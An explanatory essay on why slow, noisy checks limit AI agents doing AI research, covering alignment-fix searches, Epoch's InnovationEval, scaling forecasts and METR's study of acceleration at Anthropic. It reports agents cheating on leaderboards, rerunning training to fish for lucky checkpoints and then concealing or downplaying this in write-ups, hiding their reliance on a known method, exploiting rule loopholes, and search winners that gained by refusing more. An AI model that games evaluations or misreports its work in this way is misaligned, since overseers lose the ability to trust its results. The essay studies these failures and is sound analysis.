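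Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, because of a lucky rerun, and the researchers reported none of them as a final result. Deliberate cheating evidently had little effect on the findings. However, the search for cheating relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most attempts, but notes that this may not hold for future models.

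Even without cheating, luck can make the best method in a search look better than it is. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 on three benchmarks with 200 questions each, and reaches 0.9 on all of them. By the standard-error formula, the uncertainty in its combined score is about 2.4 points of headroom. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear about 6.5 points better than it was. The methods differed a lot in quality, so the actual inflation from this uncertainty is probably smaller, but differences between random seeds would add to it.

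Inflation of a few points can't explain a result of 82% on deception, but it matters much more when comparing similar runs. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the headroom with the shared leaderboard and forum and 17.1% without them. Repeating a run produced larger differences than that, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharing results helped.

### Larger models, with one audit in place of 30 to 50 benchmarks

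Fixing one failure can cause another, which a search that measures only the first will miss. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two searches that each covered ten kinds of harm at once, one on GLM-4-32B and one on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The list differed somewhat from the original ten and included self-harm and child safety. Twelve agents worked on each model for seven days, each with eight H100s.

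At this size, the original checks would have been too slow, because three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures would have meant 30 to 50 evaluations of every trained model. The researchers replaced them with a single Petri audit of 548 conversations, in which the judge rated each one on all ten kinds of harm.

They also had to change the scoring rule. The untrained models already did well on most of the ten, so one harm with little room for improvement could easily have set the whole geometric mean to zero. The new score took the geometric mean over only those harms that improved, then multiplied it by the share of the ten that did:

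(number improved / 10) × geometric mean of the headroom closed on those that improved.

A method that fixes one harm and leaves the other nine alone can therefore score at most 10%.

| | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| H100-hours per trained model | 47 | 71 |
| Best score that passed every test | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Average audit rating before and after | 6.20 → 4.92 | 6.54 → 4.30 |

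Each search reserved 96 GPUs for 168 hours, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for an H100, this comes to roughly $40,000, excluding the agents' model use and any extra machines for scoring. In the main study, training one candidate took half a GPU-hour.

More checks might not have helped. The winner on the 72B model appeared on the third day, and the agents trained 112 more models over the remaining 80 hours without finding a better one. They did find models with much higher scores, but mostly by making the models refuse more. The highest-scoring 32B model reached 48.0% and failed the test for excessive refusal, as did every other model that scored above the winner. Without that test, the search would have selected a model that was safer in the audit but less helpful to users.

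The two winners barely passed the refusal test. On the 72B model, the margin was 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. One would expect this if a search for safety gains uses up all the slack a test allows. It is similar to the drops in instruction-following that stayed just within the limits of the capability test.

Switching to one audit made the search affordable but cost the study its best independent test. In the main study, the researchers kept Petri for the end. Here the agents optimised the Petri score directly, and Chen and colleagues report no held-out result for either model. The gains may be real, since the researchers added tests for incoherent answers and for signs that a model knew it was being evaluated. But auditing with different models, or running a few of the original benchmarks on the winner alone, would have been a cheap way to check.

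### Sixty hours on an early Claude Opus 4.8

The researchers next had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. They again scored the results with a Petri audit of the ten failures. To keep each attempt cheap and fast, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods.

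It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

This result is better than the one Wen and colleagues got on Sonnet 4, perhaps because Sonnet 5's scores came from the Opus model itself, so nothing had to carry over from a smaller model. But this also meant that each check cost more.

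But the scores of 65% and 72% don't mean that the two models are almost equally well aligned, because the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise this particular score, whereas the production process has to handle many problems that the audit doesn't measure. The comparison of efficiency has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might well do afterwards.

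### Failures that take days to appear

All these searches depended on quick checks. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

If each check took three days, five agents that waited for every result would need 90 days to test 150 methods, compared with the two days the main runs took. The team could test all 150 at once, but then no method could build on another's results.

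Rare failures would also raise the cost. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300 runs without the failure to show that it happens in fewer than 1% of tasks. If each task takes an agent three days at $4 an hour, checking one method would cost about $86,000. With enough money, the team could run all 300 tasks in parallel and have an answer in three days.

It is less clear that capabilities would improve faster than alignment, because a company that wants its agents to do better on three-day projects also has to wait three days to see how each one turned out. The strongest reason to expect a gap is that failed projects are usually obvious and common enough to learn from, while deceptive acts may be hard to spot and too rare to learn from.

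Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising long experiments. They also propose looking for short tests that predict the outcome of long ones. The models' predictions and the short tests are both proxies, so researchers would still have to run some of the long experiments to check them.

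## Inventing a training method with 3,000 GPU-hours

The agents that worked on alignment failures could train a model in half an hour, but testing a new way to make models more capable usually takes longer. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI. Neither agent's method came close to the published one. Both agents reran almost identical training and presented the luckiest results as progress.

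### The method to match

The agents had to improve *post-training*, the training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Much of it is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. In a standard algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. GRPO then makes every word of an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below. It therefore penalizes every line of a program that fails because of one wrong character. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

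Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method called SDPO that makes use of the reasons for a failure:

1. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message.
2. The same model is shown the problem again with the feedback and, if there is one, a successful answer from the same batch.
3. The algorithm calculates how likely each word of the original answer would be now that the model has this information.
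4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards these better-informed ones.

Words that caused the error become less likely, while the probabilities of the others hardly change. The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 48.8% of a set of programming-contest problems when trained with SDPO, compared with 41.2% when trained with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

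Fable 5 and Sol had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. They started from a strong existing method and had to do the whole project themselves, from idea to write-up. Epoch measured their improvement as a share of SDPO's. On the programming figures above, a method that reached 43.9% would have achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, and one that reached 42.3% would have achieved 15%.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the existing method might also have improved with more time. At similar training times, the part of Sol's method that stayed within the task achieved only 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

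### How many runs the budget could buy

The SDPO paper gives a rough idea of what a check costs. Each of its training runs on science questions or tool use took about six hours on four GH200 chips, which are similar to the H100. That is about 24 GPU-hours, or about $60 at $2.50 an hour. If the agents' runs used about as much compute, 3,000 GPU-hours was enough for about 125 runs and cost $7,500.

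One run tests one method on one task. Testing a method on all five of the paper's science and tool-use tasks, with three seeds each, would take 15 runs and 360 GPU-hours, so the budget would cover eight methods.

The human researchers probably used more compute than the agents did. Their main comparison on these tasks covers 30 combinations of method, model and task, from three methods and two models. With three seeds for each combination, it would have taken 2,160 GPU-hours, not counting any tuning, failed ideas or programming experiments.

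Hübotter and colleagues also report that the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points for four versions of SDPO on the programming problems. A standard deviation of 1.3 points is about 17% of SDPO's gain over GRPO. A single run of a method with 15% of SDPO's gain would score below a single run of GRPO more than a quarter of the time.

The next table shows what happens if an agent reruns a method that is no better than the baseline and reports only the best result. It uses the expected maximum of several normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

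| Runs of the same method | GPU-hours | Average exaggeration | Apparent share of SDPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 1.1 points | 14% |
| 10 | 240 | 2.0 points | 26% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 2.9 points | 38% |
| 125 | 3,000 | 3.4 points | 44% |

Ten reruns would use 8% of the budget and make a worthless method look a quarter as good as SDPO. The compute per run and the variation between runs come from SDPO's published experiments, not from InnovationEval, so these figures indicate only the likely scale of the problem.

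High cost and noise make each other worse here, because an agent has to choose between testing more ideas and repeating runs to find out whether any of them work. If a run took two seconds, the agent could repeat every experiment a thousand times and the noise would hardly matter. One run per method would be enough, even at $60, if identical runs always gave the same score.

### Reruns presented as progress

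When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to improve the score, they began repeating nearly identical training runs. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and only for some of the measurements. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

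Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, even though they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. An innocent explanation is less likely for Sol, because METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, detected cheating on software tasks more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

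Agents in the alignment-failure study also resubmitted unchanged methods, but in that study a separate program posted the scores and the researchers searched the records. In InnovationEval, readers could not have learned what had happened from the write-ups alone. Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves, so the agents' reports made more work for the human checkers.

Agents can handle noise well. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a *speedrun*, where the aim is to train a model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The instructions included an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. This shows that some current agents can measure noise without being told to, but it doesn't prove that measuring it caused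 the success, because better agents may be more likely to measure it.

### What honest repetition would cost

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds before training starts and report the average across all runs. Otherwise, an agent can stop whenever the average looks good, and it will tend to stop after a lucky run.

How many runs this takes depends on the size of the improvement. The table shows how many runs of each method a team needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test. It assumes the same noise as before and 24 GPU-hours per run.

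| True improvement | Share of SDPO's gain | Runs of each method | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 points | 100% | 1 | 48 |
| 2.7 points | 35% | 4 | 192 |
| 1.1 points | 15% | 21 | 1,008 |

A team that doesn't know the noise level in advance would need somewhat more. It could reuse the baseline runs for later comparisons, but confirming an improvement as small as Sol's adjusted one would still take a third of the budget the first time.

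Searching with single runs and confirming only the winner takes less compute. Of the 125 runs, an agent could use 100 to try different variants, then give each of the best five another five runs with new seeds. If it chooses by the averages of the new runs alone, the remaining winner's curse will be small. Four more runs of the final choice would give an unbiased estimate and use 96 GPU-hours, about 3% of the budget. Someone other than the agent should carry out these last runs, because an agent that reran its experiments to get a lucky score could also rerun the confirmation.

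Comparing methods on the same seeds can save much more. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested SDPO on writing fast GPU programs, with and without feedback from running them.

| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Without feedback | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% |
| Difference | 3.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |

Each version's score varied by at least 15 points between seeds, but on the same seed the two versions differed by only 3.2 to 5.0 points. Someone who compared the best seed for the version with feedback, 35.6%, with the average for the other version, 30.4%, would have picked the worse method. Three seeds is a very small sample. Pairing by seed also works this well only if a seed affects both methods in the same way, which is more likely for two variants of one method than for two unrelated methods.

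In 42 of Prime Intellect's speedrun attempts, the agents found that two runs of the same recipe on the same seed still differ slightly, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This noise was much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent could therefore detect smaller differences between two recipes, without using more compute, by comparing them on a shared seed, and several models redesigned their tests to do this.

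Some of the noise may also come from the scoring, which takes less compute to repeat than the training. The programming test in the SDPO paper has 131 problems, and the score averages four answers to each. If a model had a 50% chance on every problem, scoring it repeatedly without retraining would give results with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The true figure is lower, since models solve some problems nearly always and others almost never. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of four would halve this part of the noise.

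Jaffe and Sherburn used a hidden set of questions for the final scores in TasteVal, which removes the benefit of a lucky fit to the visible ones. A lucky training run still helps when the model submits the trained network itself, because that network really is better than average and will also do better on the hidden set.

### Runs by models that knew the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models didn't need to invent the method, so Epoch could see whether they were able to make it work.

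GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented a different change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the published result.

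Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, and so is having them. Results in the SDPO paper show how easily someone could know the central idea and still fail. In SDPO, the model acts as its own teacher, and training is stable only if the teacher changes slowly or not at all. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change as fast as the student, the best score was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 50.6% for the best slowly changing one. The unstable version did worse than GRPO, so an agent that left out this detail could reasonably conclude that SDPO doesn't work. An ordinary programming mistake could also explain Fable 5.1's negative results.

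Some shortfall from the published score is unsurprising, because the paper's researchers had already searched for good settings. But that search is part of making a method succeed, and with about 125 runs the agents had room to do some of it.

### Did the agents lack skill, or a better checker?

Agents may have failed because they are not yet good enough at research, in which case a check that needed less compute would have helped little. The amount of compute the experiments needed and the noise in their results may therefore not explain the whole outcome.

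The size of SDPO's advantage is the best argument for this view. SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on the programming problems, almost six times the standard deviation between seeds. An agent that had thought of SDPO and implemented it properly would almost certainly have seen the improvement after running each method once. Noise could hide a small gain or create a false one, but it was very unlikely to hide the discovery Epoch was looking for.

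Even shorter tests would have been enough to show that SDPO was worth testing for longer. After an hour of training on the science and tool-use tasks, which takes four GPU-hours plus setup, SDPO was ahead of standard GRPO in nine of ten combinations of model and task. In three of those nine, it had fallen behind after five hours, so the short test has imperfect coverage.

Other studies of agents also point to a lack of skill. Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures in their agents' attempts at open-ended research. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in a design, backtracked poorly from dead ends, managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways, and cheaper GPUs would not eliminate any of these failures.

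According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a loosely worded request from a researcher. The job involved finding the right settings, choosing GPUs, starting an existing script and checking that it ran. Running the training software was therefore probably not the main difficulty for Sol. Inventing a new method also requires deciding what to change and working out what went wrong when the change doesn't help.

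The checker also seems to matter, since Fable 5 did much better when training runs took very little compute. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier. The best existing program took 1.98 seconds on one GPU, so 3,000 GPU-hours would have been enough for more than five million runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 couldn't improve on that program. Fable 5 set a new record, but it was also the most inclined to exploit loopholes in the rules.

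The strongest model in TasteVal also beat the human experts on tasks with quick feedback. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check, and some of the models they tested, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are newer than Fable 5 and Sol. Improving an existing program also differs from inventing a general method. These successes show that agents can make good use of a checker that takes little compute, not that one would have led them to SDPO.

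The limited compute budget may have affected which ideas the agents could recognize as good. Experimenting on smaller models is the obvious way to stretch the budget, but SDPO only slightly outperformed GRPO on the smaller Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Agents that screened ideas on those models would probably have rejected SDPO, just as researchers with only small student models would have rejected one of Burns and colleagues' best techniques. The rejection could then have looked like poor judgement, when the cause was the poor coverage of tests on small models.

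A lack of research skill seems the better explanation for the agents' failure to match SDPO, because SDPO's advantage was large enough to see and the paper itself didn't close the gap. Cost and noise better explain why the small improvements the agents reported can't be taken at face value. The limited number of runs probably also contributed to the failure to match SDPO, but a study with one budget and one target method can't show how much.

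Epoch could find out by changing the checker while keeping the agents the same. A scoring service could return the average of ten fresh seeds but count this as one run against the agents' budget. If the agents still found nothing comparable to SDPO, noise would not be the reason. Giving them 30,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,000 would test the effect of a larger compute budget. Human experts could also attempt the task with the original budget, as they did in TasteVal. If they succeeded, that budget would have been enough for a skilled researcher.

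To test an agent's ability to judge results separately from its ideas and execution, researchers could give it ten finished methods, one of them a correct implementation of SDPO, and ask it to find the best within the budget. An agent that could do this but never produced a comparable method would need better ideas or better engineering. Epoch could also rerun the code from Fable 5.1's abandoned SDPO attempt with several new seeds, which would take less compute. If the code reliably beat the baseline, noisy or badly chosen experiments had misled the agent. If it reliably failed to beat the baseline, the implementation was at fault, and more runs of the same code would not have helped.

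## Frontier model development, where the final check is a full training run

Epoch's agents had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a better training method. To be certain that such a method improves its best model, a company has to train that model with it, which can take a thousand times as much computing. No developer can do this for every idea, so companies test ideas on small models first and use the results to predict the outcome of a full run.

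### From small runs to the full one

Suppose a researcher has a new *optimizer*, the algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. The researcher trains one small model with it and one without it, then compares their *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. If the new optimizer gives a lower loss, the researcher repeats the comparison on larger models, then draws a line through the results and extends it to predict the loss at full size. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes using this kind of forecast to predict the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing.

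Few companies publish the cost of a full run. The Chinese company DeepSeek did in its technical report on the V3 model (2024), which gives 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, priced at $2 per GPU-hour. The other rows below scale that figure down, and their chip counts are illustrative.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth of full size | 279 | $560 | 35 hours on 8 chips |
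| One hundredth of full size | 27,880 | $56,000 | 54 hours on 512 chips |
| Full size | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million | 57 days on 2,048 chips |

DeepSeek's total leaves out its earlier research and test runs. Newer models probably cost far more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or about 17-fold over two years.

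By the earlier latency formula, an AI that cuts preparation from ten hours to one speeds up the cycle by 25% with the small run and by less than 1% with the full run. Most of what AI can add therefore has to come through the smaller runs.

Full runs are so rare that each one tests many new ideas together, and its result doesn't show which of them helped. Small tests of each idea separately can also mislead about how well the ideas will work together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a series of known improvements to language models, they needed 7.9 times less computing than with the old design. Multiplying the gains from separate tests had predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

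### Gains that change with scale

Researchers often express an improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method needs 10 GPU-hours to match what the old one achieves in 20, its gain is 2. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse. The table shows two hypothetical methods. Method A's gain falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute, and method B's rises by 30%.

| Share of full-run computing | Gain from A | Gain from B |
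|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.60 | 0.91 |
| 1/100 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 1/10 | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| Full run | 0.82 | 2.00 |

A team that tested only the smallest models would wrongly keep A and discard B. For example, method A might give small models something that large ones learn anyway from their extra data.

Testing at two sizes shows the trend, but extending it to the full run magnifies the noise. If chance typically shifts each of the first two results by 10%, it will shift the forecast for the full run by about 50%. Adding a run at a hundredth of full size cuts this to about 22%, so medium-sized runs are worth paying for even when the results of the small ones look clear.

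The best evidence that real gains depend on scale comes from comparing transformers with the LSTMs they replaced. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

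By contrast, the changes researchers have made to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested, so small runs seem to be a fair guide to many routine improvements. Researchers relying on small runs would also have chosen the transformer over the LSTM, but they would have badly underestimated its importance.

Small runs did lead to the wrong rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, favoured larger models, while Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, called for model and data to grow equally. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan scaling partly to the small models used to derive it. The two rules perform about equally well at those sizes but diverge as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, assuming that developers had actually followed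 Kaplan scaling.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their estimates for large models are also long extrapolations from small runs. Later work has nonetheless accepted the main finding. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats it as a multiplier that grows with a model's total compute. It also notes that some innovations may work only with one company's own combination of models and hardware, so tests elsewhere would not detect them at any size.

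*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithm quality *A*. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, capability is 5,000. If AI researchers then raise *A* twentyfold to 1,000, capability only doubles to 10,000, because the model is too small to benefit from the rest of the improvement. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger ones. If computing stopped growing, AI researchers might look for methods that suit the existing size.

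### Whether more ideas can replace more experiments

Many people expect AI that does AI research to speed up its own progress, since each improved model would be a better researcher. The usual objection is that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so if a company uses AI to multiply its researchers but doesn't add chips, new ideas will have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. A good researcher can rule out a bad idea without testing it, or design one run to test three ideas. Economists measure this kind of replacement with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing. If the firm then uses 20% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2.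 If it uses only 5% more, because computing is a poor replacement for researchers, the elasticity is 0.5.

The same number determines what extra labour is worth when computing stays fixed. If both inputs start out equally important, multiplying labour by *L* multiplies research output by

(½ + ½ × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *L*.

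| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below 1, the supply of experiments sets a limit that adding AI labour cannot raise. Above 1, extra labour always helps, and in this example it helps a lot.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, and got two incompatible answers. When they measured raw computing, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing. It was −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models. A negative value makes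 no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two answers differ because computing became much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster. If the price of computing halves while a full run comes to need four times as much of it, raw computing is half as expensive but a full-sized experiment costs twice as much. In the first calculation, companies shifted their spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if it can replace labour. In the second, they shifted it towards something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

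Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments at the same value for every company and year, so any response to prices has to show up in the number of staff. The first estimate also changed when they took account of the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if it described research correctly.

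The disagreement is about coverage. A company with a third of a full run's computing to spare can run 333 useful experiments if a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, but none if only full-sized tests are informative. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't alter their estimate of the elasticity or the conditions for runaway progress. But AI could loosen the limit if it kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

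The TasteVal results suggest that better judgement can replace some computing, but those experiments ran on a single chip, so they are weak evidence about a 57-day run.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, which had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models.

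The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then. Some of the models were unreleased.

| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
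| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team wasn't unanimous. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, so the range across methods is a better measure of the overall uncertainty. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rate look faster.

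METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase would come from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had mattered in late 2025. A single new technique can change such a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

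Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors speed up.

The redactions matter most for the question of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers can't tell whether small runs had become better predictors, whether Anthropic expected to buy enough chips, or whether METR meant something else. A company can also accelerate while experiments remain its main constraint, as long as it keeps paying for more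 of them.

### Twelve times faster at a desk, twice as fast overall

Measures of staff productivity at Anthropic have risen much more than the index. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

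Both figures should be treated with caution. In an experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that using AI made tasks take 19% longer. A later round pointed to an 18% speed-up among some of the same people, but the confidence interval included zero, and METR suspected that the programmers and tasks that gained most had dropped out. It also warns that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In a survey that separates speed from value, METR (2026) notes that people may save time on work that wasn't worth doing before. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that if researchers produce eight times as much code of the same quality as before, they have become more than twice as productive, but some colleagues disagree.

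Even if staff are 12 times faster, overall progress could easily be only twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, and that finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would at first require researchers to be four to nine times faster, but would now require them to be about ten times faster, because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

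The elasticity formula gives a rough version of the same calculation. The table assumes that staff work 12 times faster, computing for experiments is unchanged, and better methods previously supplied half of all progress. It ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Elasticity | Progress in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 times as fast | 3.0 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
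| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

METR's central estimate fits an elasticity near 1, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers nearly every value in the last column. Either scarce experiments or staff overestimating their own speed would explain the gap between 12 and 2, so the gap can't show how scarce experiments are.

METR's findings seem hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, at which AI labour would have added nothing, only if Anthropic had no more computing for experiments than before. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. In the model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour raised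 to the power 0.55 times experiment computing raised to the power 0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would deserve 55% of the credit. METR's 80% would then split into 44% from AI itself and 36% from the extra computing.

Tadepalli has no figures from Anthropic and infers the extra computing from what a sensible company would do. Dividing the credit between computing and ideas is also partly a matter of accounting, because the company would have had little use for the extra computing without the extra ideas. Still, the argument identifies the most important missing number, which is how much experiment computing grew during the year. If it grew tenfold, costly checks could still impose a tight limit despite the acceleration, but if it hardly grew, the limit must be loose.

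The interviews suggest that preparation used to be a limit as well. One researcher told METR that people had skipped some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. The latency formula predicts this when a test takes hours and preparation takes days. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

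Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing and investment.

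In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

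The two accounts may be consistent. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be a major reason progress continues, even if it doesn't speed progress up. The lab's release of four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November doesn't show that progress sped up, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October account deserves more weight because it is based on a measured trend, whereas the reports of the interview give no figure for AI's contribution.

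Google's experience shows that a lab can automate most of its coding without a visible gain in overall progress. Training runs were not necessarily the obstacle, because the 88% figure is at least as much evidence that the obstacle was the time of the people who direct and correct the AI.

### Evidence from tasks that are easy to grade

AECI measures progress on tasks with clear answers, so METR's result comes from the part of AI development where checks have the best coverage. Researchers can score each small run on such tasks automatically and keep whatever works, but they have no such score for whether a model gives wise advice or stays honest over a month of work. Progress on those qualities could have doubled or stalled without changing the index. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes further gains harder to measure.

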